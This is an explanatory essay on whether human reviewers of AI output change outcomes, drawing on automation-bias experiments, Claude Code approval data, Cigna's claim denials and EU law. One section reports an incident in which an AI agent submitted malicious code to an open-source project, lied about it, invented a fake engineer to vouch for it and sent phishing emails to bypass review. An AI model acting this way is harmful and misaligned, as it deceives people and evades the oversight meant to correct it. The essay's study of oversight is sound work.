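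Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions, at least in reading mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. But neither the heart-sound experiment nor the trial with analysts found that experience reliably helped.

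Counting how often reviewers repeat an AI's mistakes is misleading without a comparison group, because they might have made the same mistakes unaided. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who saw a wrong AI suggestion gave a matching wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), but physicians who never saw the suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference was not statistically significant.

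Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, found that physicians struggled to learn from patient outcomes that contradicted an AI. The AI wrongly sorted fictitious patients into those highly sensitive to a treatment and those barely sensitive to it. The physicians gave the treatment and received feedback on how the patients fared, which could have taught them that all the patients were equally sensitive.

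### Seeing an error and leaving it

A reviewer may notice an error and still not correct it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each saw a student's exercise with five answers already labelled correct or incorrect and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. In one version, four answers were correct, so the mark should have been 8. In the other, only one was correct, so it should have been 2. The researchers told teachers at random that the proposed mark came from a colleague or an AI.

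When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague finished an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark, and those who thought it came from an AI finished 1.59 points away. Leaving the mark at 5 would have put them 3 points away, so the first group corrected a little over half of the error and the second a little under half. The paper's headline figure is that the AI label made the remaining error 22% larger, based on a regression estimate of 0.30 points. The raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. When the mark was too generous, the label made no statistically significant difference.

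Teachers could find the fair mark by counting the correct answers, so the experiment mostly tested whether they would correct an error they could easily find. Many left much of the error in place even when they thought a colleague had made it. They deferred more to harsh marks they thought came from the AI, and Goulas and colleagues attribute over half of this difference to beliefs about the AI's ability and responsibility. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the AI less favourably than the colleague on average. Each teacher marked only one invented exercise, with no real student affected, and might take more care over a class they know.

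Discrimination is much harder to spot in a single case. In a European Commission study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul and colleagues had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with advice from either an AI designed to be fair or one that discriminated. Participants were equally likely to follow either AI, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Their choices showed less gender bias with the fair AI, though their own prejudices still had an effect.

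In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the study points to a need for guidance on when to override the AI. Guidance might help with openly unfair recommendations. But if an AI slightly favours men, any one recommendation to hire a man may look reasonable. The bias would show up only in a comparison of recommendations across many applicants, and one reviewer may never see enough of them.

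### Explanations and the option to intervene

Developers often add explanations so that reviewers can check an AI's reasoning. Jacqueline Lane of Harvard Business School and colleagues tested such explanations in an experiment with MIT Solve, a programme that supports projects addressing social problems. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 community screeners evaluated 48 entries to a competition on health equity. Some worked unaided, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, and others saw the recommendation with a written rationale. An early account, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), set out to compare how the two kinds of help affected assessments of measurable criteria and matters of personal judgement.

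iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that, in the later analysis, recommendations alone improved decision quality. Adding explanations made evaluators more likely to follow the AI and less likely to challenge it when it was wrong, without improving quality. Under the override formula, an explanation helps if reviewers reject fewer correct recommendations without accepting more wrong ones, but a fluent rationale can easily lead them to accept more of both. For early-stage projects, though, it is a matter of judgement which recommendations were wrong.

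The option to intervene can also make people more willing to use an algorithm without improving its results. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) had 292 people choose between recommendations from an algorithm and an equally accurate person in an online prediction task. They chose the algorithm 7 percentage points more often if they could adjust its recommendations than if they had to delegate the decision completely. But they were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate, and having a human in the loop lowered accuracy overall. A company that looked only at uptake might wrongly conclude that oversight was working.

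The reviewer in the opening example kept the same skill and attention as the AI improved, but real reviewers may not. Dell’Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that better AI gives people less reason to stay attentive, so a better system can lead to worse results from the person and AI together. He hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés and randomly varied the quality of the AI helping them. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and were less accurate than those with the worse one. If the same happens in other jobs, reviewers would notice a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer.

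### When reviewers add accuracy

Reviewers can still be useful. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so if the pattern still holds, ordinary review now adds accuracy on fewer tasks.

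A less accurate reviewer can still help by having information the AI lacks. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 decisions right, a nurse alone gets 80, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 26 decisions, with the AI right on 18 and the nurse on 8. Accuracy falls to 80% if the nurse always overrides the AI and stays at 90% if the nurse never does. Now suppose that in six of the disagreements the nurse knows about an allergy missing from the patient's record, and is right in five. Overriding the AI only in those six cases raises accuracy to 94%.

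The nurse therefore has to recognise which disagreements are worth insisting on. Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, argues that people are bad at this because they mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so follow AI advice less when it would help most. He argues that decision makers who know this about themselves should commit in advance to deferring, like Odysseus binding himself to the mast. That would be sensible if the AI has all the information the reviewer has. In the nurse's case it would discard what only the nurse can contribute, so a better rule might be to defer unless the reviewer can name a relevant fact that the AI lacked.

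In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated how precise their own information was. People also made less effort when the AI was confident. These findings are compatible with the experiments in which people deferred too much, because one reviewer can override too many correct outputs and still miss too many wrong ones. The override formula counts both as losses. Agarwal and colleagues use such measurements to work out which cases an organisation should automate and which it should give to a person with AI help. Automating some cases could also let reviewers spend longer on each of the others.

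Review is easier when mistakes leave evidence that a person can check. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) compared teams assessing whether published social science research could be reproduced. People doing this work can rerun an analysis and compare the output with the published numbers, so they don't have to rely on whether an answer sounds plausible. Teams led by people with AI assistance did better than teams led by AI, which suggests that the people contributed something. They did no better than teams without AI, so the assistance added no clear benefit. Stronger AI agents could change either result.

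Reviewers also need enough time to use what they know, though these experiments provide less evidence about that. Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent longer on the résumés and were more accurate when their AI was worse, but he varied the quality of the AI, not the time available. The analysts in Herdagdelen and colleagues' trial had about an hour and still mostly followed the agent. Time probably helps little unless reviewers use it to look for evidence or consider an alternative.

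### Justified deference and failed oversight

A reviewer who never overrides an AI may be doing nothing wrong. Suppose two reviewers each approve 1,000 outputs, all of them correct. One checks every output against the source documents, and the other clicks "approve" without reading. Their records are identical, so a high approval rate in real use can't show whether a reviewer is checking. An experimenter could tell them apart by planting 50 errors in the outputs. If the first reviewer caught 40 and the second caught none, this would show that only the first was overseeing the system.

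Deference is justified when a reviewer has good reason to think the AI is more reliable on the case at hand, and would stop deferring if that reason no longer held. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment had good reason to defer at first because the researchers had told them the AI was 96% accurate. Most then failed to notice how strongly the recordings contradicted that figure. An experiment in which the AI is always right could not have revealed this failure.

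Whether the analysts were right to follow the agent depends on what their employer wanted. If it wanted a competent analysis, following the agent was reasonable and might have helped them avoid errors. If it wanted an independent opinion, 86% agreement with a coin flip is a serious failure, but an auditor looking only for mistakes would miss it because each choice was defensible.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest two possible standards for successful medical oversight: people working with the AI should do better than the AI alone, or they should do no worse than people working unaided. Their participants failed the first standard while the AI was 90% accurate, and the second once it deteriorated. To meet the first standard, a hospital needs reviewers who rarely overrule good recommendations, and to meet the second, it needs a way to notice when the AI has become worse than its doctors. Schlicker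 and colleagues think developers and hospitals may be better able to notice this than physicians under time pressure, because they can track errors across many patients.

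## Does human review change outcomes in working systems?

Outside experiments, an insurer or a software company usually has only a log of what its reviewers approved and how quickly. The log rarely shows what would have happened without human review.

### Approving a coding agent's commands

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

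Even approval rates this high are weak evidence about whether users read the requests. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and users turn down 3% of the harmless ones because they'd prefer something else. They would approve 96.9% of requests if they caught every dangerous command, and 97.0% if they caught none.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work, so they are willing to say no. They probably read plans more closely than commands, but plans also give them more to disagree with. Many had stopped reviewing commands. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission requests or told the software to stop asking about shell commands (instructions to the computer's operating system), and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off.

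To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier behind its "auto mode", which checks actions in place of the user. The figures it published give this breakdown:

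| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

On their own, the testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Alongside the classifier, they would have stopped only six that it missed, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. A reviewer's influence therefore depends on what else would have checked the command, though the review takes just as long either way. The testers also got worse with repetition, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

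Real developers might do better, because their own files are at risk. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because auto mode lets its agent work longer without stopping. Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that a safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But an AI model graded the harm, and people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

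Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers in August, but still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its earlier article helps to explain why. The classifier at the time missed 17% of 52 real overreaching actions that the agent had attempted inside the company. Anthropic acknowledged that switching to auto mode could be a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully.

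### Interrupting, planning and stopping

Experienced users seem to rely less on approving each step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users let the agent run for longer but interrupted it more often during complex tasks. According to a summary of the study on jc-aiwiki, use of automatic approval rises from 20% among new users to over 40% among those with at least 750 sessions, while the interruption rate rises from 5% to about 9%.

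An interruption is better evidence of influence than an approval, because the agent would otherwise have carried on. It doesn't show that the user was right to interrupt. Experienced users may also set the agent harder tasks, which would give them more reason to step in.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly use coding agents. The developers described four kinds of oversight: setting limits before the agent starts, planning with it, watching it work, and reviewing the result. They found the agent's code hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. A developer who does this leaves the judgment of whether the code is correct to whoever wrote the tests, which may be the agent. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the sample is too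 small to show how common this reliance on tests is or how many faults it lets through.

Redesigning what reviewers see may not be enough to fix this. In a small laboratory study (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*), a new display helped people find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

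Companies nevertheless depend heavily on human judgement. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed practitioners about 86 agent systems in live or pilot use. It found that 74% relied mainly on people for evaluation, and that 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The survey drew heavily on the researchers' professional networks, and the shares may have changed since 2025.

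The 74% measures effort, since the survey didn't record how often people's judgement changed a result. The step limit is somewhat better evidence of influence, because it caps how much the agent can do between checks even when the person checking is tired. But 80% of the practitioners had deployed agents to raise productivity, and every minute spent checking reduces that gain.

### 300,000 denials in 100 hours

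Institutions had the same problem before AI agents. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading*, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported for the US newsroom ProPublica that doctors at the health insurer Cigna were rejecting claims without opening patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former company doctor told them. A program called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") identified claims that did not meet the company's requirements, and doctors signed off on the denials. InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims* repeats ProPublica's figures of more than 300,000 denials in two months at an average of 1.2 seconds each, which comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time.

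The review time is more informative here than an approval rate would be. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors could not have added any information from the file that the program lacked. Their signatures may still have mattered, because if an insurer needs a doctor's approval to deny a claim on medical grounds, Cigna could not have issued these denials without the signatures. But even then, the doctors would have affected only whether Cigna could issue denials, with almost no influence over which patients received one.

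Cigna called the article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the resulting lawsuits misunderstood how PxDx works. In a statement quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, it described the process as an industry-standard review, similar to one the US government's health insurance agency has used. If matching a procedure to a diagnosis needs no medical judgement, the denials might be right, but the signatures would still not be evidence that a doctor had reviewed them. A federal court in California let a class action against Cigna go ahead in March 2025, according to NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025).

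Criminal justice officials usually spend longer on each case, but they too may rarely override a rating. Catalonia's prisons use a tool called RisCanvi to rate how likely prisoners are to reoffend or become violent. The newspaper La Vanguardia reported in 2021 that staff departed from its rating in only 3.2% of cases. That figure may understate their influence, because staff also assess the risk factors that produce the rating. Someone who thinks a prisoner is dangerous can raise the rating through those assessments and then have no reason to override it.

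More frequent overrides aren't necessarily better. Judges in Kentucky see a risk score before they set bail. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright found that they were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for a Black defendant than for a white defendant with a similar score. The judges influenced the outcomes, but they treated similar people differently.

### A student and a pull request

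In July 2026, human review stopped an AI agent's attack on a real software project. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well agents could break into a simulated network, and had given them internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in ten of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model submitted malicious code to an open-source project as a *pull request*, a proposed change that a project's maintainer can accept or refuse. The agent then invented people to press the maintainer to accept the code.

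Reuters (2026) identified the project as myNetwork, a network-scanning program, and found that the person who raised the alarm, Sinan Can Demir, had no duty to review the code. He was a computer science student in Texas looking for projects to improve his CV. Demir posted a warning that the code would install malware. The agent denied this and used a second account, in the name of a German engineer called Lena Brandt, to vouch for the code.

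Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that he ran the code in an isolated environment, used Anthropic's Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer then closed the pull request for security reasons.

The maintainer's influence is unusually clear, because accepting the request would have put the malicious code into the project. Demir probably influenced the outcome too, but this is harder to establish because the maintainer might have spotted the problem without him. The case shows that people can stop a capable and dishonest agent if they have the power to refuse, a way to check its claims and enough time, though a single case can't show how often they would succeed.

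It also helped that open-source projects keep outside code out until a maintainer accepts it, so any delay worked against the agent. By contrast, a Claude Code user who hesitates over a permission request delays their own work. Demir also gained nothing if the change went through. The agent had also tried to avoid review altogether by sending phishing emails to get login details that would have let it accept the change itself.

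AISI's own oversight worked less well. It had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they ran. It discovered the problem on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, when a general security system flagged data leaving through the Tor anonymity network. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. If Demir had found an internship, the maintainer might have had no advice on the code except from two engineers the agent had invented.

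### When European law disregards a reviewer

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Under official guidance quoted in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), a company can't avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software decides. If someone routinely applies automatic profiles "without any actual influence on the result", the decision still counts as solely automated.

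This is close to the counterfactual definition of influence. On a literal reading, though, a careful reviewer who rightly agreed with every recommendation would not count either.

In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German agency whose credit scores lenders used to decide whether to give people loans. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The agency can therefore fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if someone at the bank makes the final decision.

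In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that human involvement was more than symbolic when it deactivated several drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. Uber had said that its staff reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this. In a related case against the ride-hailing company Ola, the appeal court treated drivers' automatically generated fraud scores and earnings profiles as automated decision-making.

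Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and, for some systems, 2 August 2028.

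Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act settles what good human review looks like. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) notes that no one has yet fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful under the GDPR. Levitina (2024) argues in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that both laws fall short on the quality of oversight.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. It also describes assumptions that organisations wrongly make, which Fox Rothschild's *12 Myths About Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Systems* (2025) summarises. These include the beliefs that a system will hand over to a person in unusual situations, that its suggestions don't affect human judgement,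 and that a decision isn't automated if someone supervises it.

Reviewers also do not always have the authority to disagree with a system. In 2020, the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Even reviewers who have the authority to disagree may hesitate to use it, because they expect trouble if the system turns out to have been right.

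The EDPS suggests that organisations should treat a system as if it were deciding alone when people rely heavily on its recommendations. Organisations could then no longer assume that a person's presence made the process safe.

### Blame without control

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies that call for such oversight. Green concluded that people are generally unable to do the oversight the policies require. He also argued that the policies can do harm by making flawed algorithms look acceptable. An official who might have rejected an unreliable tool can approve it on the grounds that someone will check its output.

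Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow it. This process would be slow, and evidence from a trial might not hold once reviewers got used to the system. But it would test the assumption behind most of these policies, that human oversight works.

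Poor oversight can also shift responsibility. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest person can take the blame for something they barely controlled, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. She calls this person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, whose autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors. The pilots had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and they lost control. Elish argues that accounts focusing on their errors neglected how automation had left them unprepared.

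Permission requests could put software users in the same position. If a developer approves a destructive command after 50 harmless ones, the log shows that the developer authorised it. But in Anthropic's test, about 95% of people that far into a session also approved a destructive command. An investigator who blamed the developer's carelessness would overlook a predictable design failure.

Elish's idea doesn't excuse every reviewer. Someone who has the time, information and authority to check, and chooses not to, deserves some of the blame. It is harder to judge a doctor who could have opened the file but works in a system designed on the assumption that nobody will.

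### Losing the skill to review

Reviewers may also become less capable the longer they work with automation. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation takes away the practice operators need but still leaves them to handle unusual events.

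Mitchell and colleagues' argument covers both tiredness and loss of skill. They ran no experiment, but draw on studies of automation, developers' own reports and research on skills such as essay writing. The drop in refusals from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test is good evidence of fading attention, which a break might restore. Lost skill would take longer to recover, and there is less evidence for it.

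Some of the more direct evidence comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish medical centres. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after the centres introduced AI for other examinations. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

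Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they don't show that it has happened. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries. The approvals would then influence the model, but in a way that makes later review harder.

Their proposals include regular work without AI, enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and planted errors to check whether reviewers are still paying attention. They also suggest having people record their own view first, though this brought no overall benefit in the heart-sound experiment. They want organisations to choose reviewers who don't benefit from approving the output. They accept that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse to judge performance.

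Mitchell and colleagues argue that people can't be expected to adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions, and the person has to keep track of a whole plan while it runs. They also argue that agents are improving too fast for people to have time to adapt. This seems right about following an agent step by step, but it is less convincing about oversight in general, since experienced Claude Code users have already begun to approve less and interrupt more.

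Auto mode follows part of their advice by having automatic checks handle routine matters and leaving people the decisions that need judgement. But it could worsen the problem Bainbridge described. Claude Code goes back to asking the user when the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The user then has to judge a difficult case after little recent practice with easy ones.

### The case for keeping mandatory review

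Defenders of mandatory review can accept most of these findings and still want a person to have the final say. A paper from France's data protection regulator, CNIL (2024), argues that some decisions require more than an estimate of what is likely, because a judge also has to weigh ethical concerns, social context and long-term consequences. If review is meant to ensure that a person considers these things, a reviewer could be worth having even where the software predicts more accurately.

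That argument supports giving reviewers enough time and authority to do the weighing. It doesn't justify a process like the one ProPublica described at Cigna, where no one considered the patient's circumstances. It also doesn't address Green's worry that a promise of review can help a bad system win approval.

Regulators mostly respond by asking for better review. The EDPS (2026) says in a checklist that the effectiveness of oversight depends heavily on how organisations design it and carry it out, and that high-risk uses need more formal and robust checks than low-risk ones. An organisation with a fixed budget could therefore review fewer cases more thoroughly. The 100 hours that Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on 300,000 denials would have allowed ten minutes each for 600 of them. If Cigna had chosen those 600 at random, the doctors could have estimated how often the program was wrong.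 Defenders of mandatory review would reasonably object that the other 299,400 patients were also entitled to have a doctor look at their claims.

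## How can influence be told apart from effort?

A company can easily count its reviewers, their hours and their cost, so outsiders tend to see those figures. Finding out what the reviewers changed takes an experiment. Outsiders can learn something from the spending figures, but sometimes very little.

### What spending tells an outsider

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer controls its chatbot's behaviour, then learns that the developer spends heavily on human feedback and review. Suppose also that 90% of developers with control spend heavily, as do 80% of those without it. Among 200 developers, half of them with control, 170 spend heavily, and 90 of those have control. The regulator's estimate should therefore rise from 50% to about 53%.

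In general,

odds of control after the news = odds before × P(heavy spending | control) / P(heavy spending | no control).

The fraction, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio, is 1.125 here, so the odds barely change. The size of the budget doesn't appear in the formula, so a budget of $100 million is better evidence than one of $10 million only if developers without control are relatively less likely to spend that much. If just 10% of developers without control spent heavily, the same news would raise the regulator's belief to 90%.

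Low spending would be more informative in this example. Of the 30 developers that spend little, only ten have control, so the regulator's belief would fall to 33%. A regulator can therefore consistently worry about a company with no reviewers and be only slightly reassured by one with thousands.

The percentages are invented. Real ones would be hard to collect, because someone would first have to find out which developers have control. But developers without it have plenty of reasons to spend heavily. Customers ask about oversight, competitors pay for it, some laws require it, and managers may believe it works.

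### What a costly signal can show

The economist Michael Spence worked out in the 1970s when an expensive action can reveal something hidden. In his best-known example, some job applicants would produce 1 unit and others 2, but employers can't tell which are which. They pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting that much education raises a worker's pay by 1, but it costs the less productive workers 1.5 and the more productive workers 0.75, so only the more productive get it. Employers can therefore identify the more productive workers by their education, even though in this model it teaches them nothing.

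A costly signal works because it costs one group more than the other. Paying reviewers doesn't work this way, since a reviewer earns the same wage whether or not anyone reads the reviews. Acting on the reviews costs extra, in retraining and delayed launches, so a review programme may even be cheaper for a developer that ignores it.

Heavy spending on oversight can show that a developer has resources. It can also suggest commitment, because a company that planned to abandon oversight next year would be less likely to build a permanent team for it. But a rich and committed developer can still have no influence if, for example, a software fault keeps its reviewers' judgements out of the training data.

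A guarantee would fit Spence's model better, because only a developer with good reviewers could offer one cheaply. Suppose a developer lets an outsider plant 100 errors in its reviewers' queue and promises to pay $10,000 for each one they miss. It would pay $50,000 if the reviewers missed five and $900,000 if they missed 90.

### Why people read too much into effort

In 2004, the psychologist Justin Kruger and colleagues proposed that people use effort as a shortcut for judging quality, a tendency they called the *effort heuristic*. In three experiments, people rated a poem, a painting and a suit of armour more highly if they believed the work had taken longer. One group heard that the poem had taken 18 hours, and another that it had taken four. In the armour experiment, effort mattered more when quality was hard to judge.

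The evidence has weakened somewhat since. According to FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, a 2023 team reproduced the painting result but not the poem result, and a revised poem experiment gave mixed results. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, presented some people with the idea that good art takes effort and others with the idea that it takes talent, and found that people's inferences from effort to quality were easy to change. None of these experiments concerned AI. If the heuristic applies to oversight, the conditions favour it, because outsiders can rarely judge the quality of a company's review for themselves.

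People also seem to care much more about whether they can change a machine's answer than about how far they can change it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict how 20 real high school students had ranked in a maths test. Participants chose whether to earn a bonus based on their own forecasts or on those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose it, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

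A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied the size of the permitted adjustment:

| Permitted change to each forecast | Share who chose the model | Average change they made |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |

The differences between the last three groups were not statistically significant. Yet an adjustment of two percentiles could reduce an average error only from 17.5 to 15.5, even if every change went the right way.

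Choosing the adjustable model was sensible, because people with that option relied on the model more and made better forecasts. The experiment measured their willingness to use the model but didn't measure whether they overestimated their influence. Still, it suggests that a company could gain almost as much acceptance by letting people make tiny changes as large ones. In a third experiment, people who could modify the forecasts were also more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe the model was better than they were.

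### Training without the feedback

A developer can test annotators' influence directly by training a model twice, once with their labels and once without, and comparing the two versions' answers to the same questions. Training the second version on reversed labels instead gives a sharper contrast, because it then learns to prefer the answers the annotators rejected.

The test needs many conversations. Suppose the version without the labels gives harmful advice in 8% of 1,000 test conversations, and the version with them does so in 6%. The margin of error on that difference is about 2.2 percentage points, so the labels may have had no effect. With 10,000 conversations for each version, the margin falls to about 0.7 points. Training also adds random variation, which more test conversations can't remove. Two training runs on identical data can produce slightly different models, so the developer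 has to repeat the training several times to see how much the results vary by chance.

Training a large model repeatedly is expensive. A developer can repeatedly train a small one instead, but the small model may respond differently to the same feedback.

The estimate of annotators' influence also depends on what replaces their labels. A developer that stopped paying annotators would probably use AI labels instead, so a comparison with no labels at all could exaggerate what the annotators add. Removing annotators one at a time can understate it. If three annotators give the same answer to every question, removing any one of them may change almost nothing, though removing all three could change the model a great deal. Adding up their separate effects would then wrongly suggest that the group had almost no influence.

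### Tracing behaviour to particular labels

Retraining a model separately for each of 100,000 labels would be hopeless, so researchers estimate the result. An *influence function* calculates how a trained model would change if one training example counted for slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied the method to reward models. They compared each label with a small *validation set*, a collection of examples that show the judgement they want. The formula for a label d is

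influence(d) = −∇L · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(d).

Here ∇ℓ(d) describes how the label pushes on the model's weights, H measures how strongly the rest of the training data hold the weights in place, and ∇L describes how the validation error changes as the weights move. A positive result means the label increases the validation error.

Suppose a model has a single weight, ∇ℓ(d) is −0.4, H is 2 and ∇L is −3. Giving the label more emphasis moves the weight up at a rate of 0.4 / 2 = 0.2, and the error falls by 3 for each unit the weight moves up. The influence is therefore 0.2 × −3 = −0.6, which means the label helps reduce the error.

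A real reward model has too many weights for an exact calculation. Min and colleagues used an approximation and compressed the data for each label from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 labels, the compression took 11.1 hours and the rest of the calculation took about a minute and a half. An earlier method took 28.8 hours.

Researchers tested the method by reversing some labels in a set of 15,000 to favour longer answers regardless of quality. Given one reversed label and one ordinary label at random, the method would rank the reversed one as more harmful about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For labels reversed to favour flattery, the figure was 71%. Flipping the labels that the method identified as harmful and retraining the reward model improved its accuracy on the validation sets.

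They also searched Anthropic's public collection of human comparisons for mistakes that nobody had planted. Reviewers judged 47 of the 100 labels the method ranked as most harmful to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random labels. The method is therefore a good way to choose which labels to recheck, but a developer who deleted everything it flagged would also lose many good labels, since 38 of the 100 were correct and 15 were ties.

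Whoever picks the validation set decides which labels count as harmful, so a developer could choose examples that make its annotators look good. As few as 50 examples were enough, but the success rate fell from 80% to 62% when the examples came from a different dataset.

The results also cover only the reward model. A label with a large effect on the reward model may have almost none on the chatbot, for instance if a strong penalty keeps the chatbot close to its earlier behaviour. Min and colleagues tested a model with 8 billion weights, and they warn that errors in the approximation may grow with larger models, where the exact calculation needs too much computing power to run as a check.

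### Planting errors in the queue

The most direct test of reviewers is to add known errors to their normal work and count how many they catch. Anthropic did this when it inserted dangerous commands into testers' coding sessions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a proposal for organising oversight of AI that writes and tests software, recommends repeating the test over time to see whether reviewers' attention fades.

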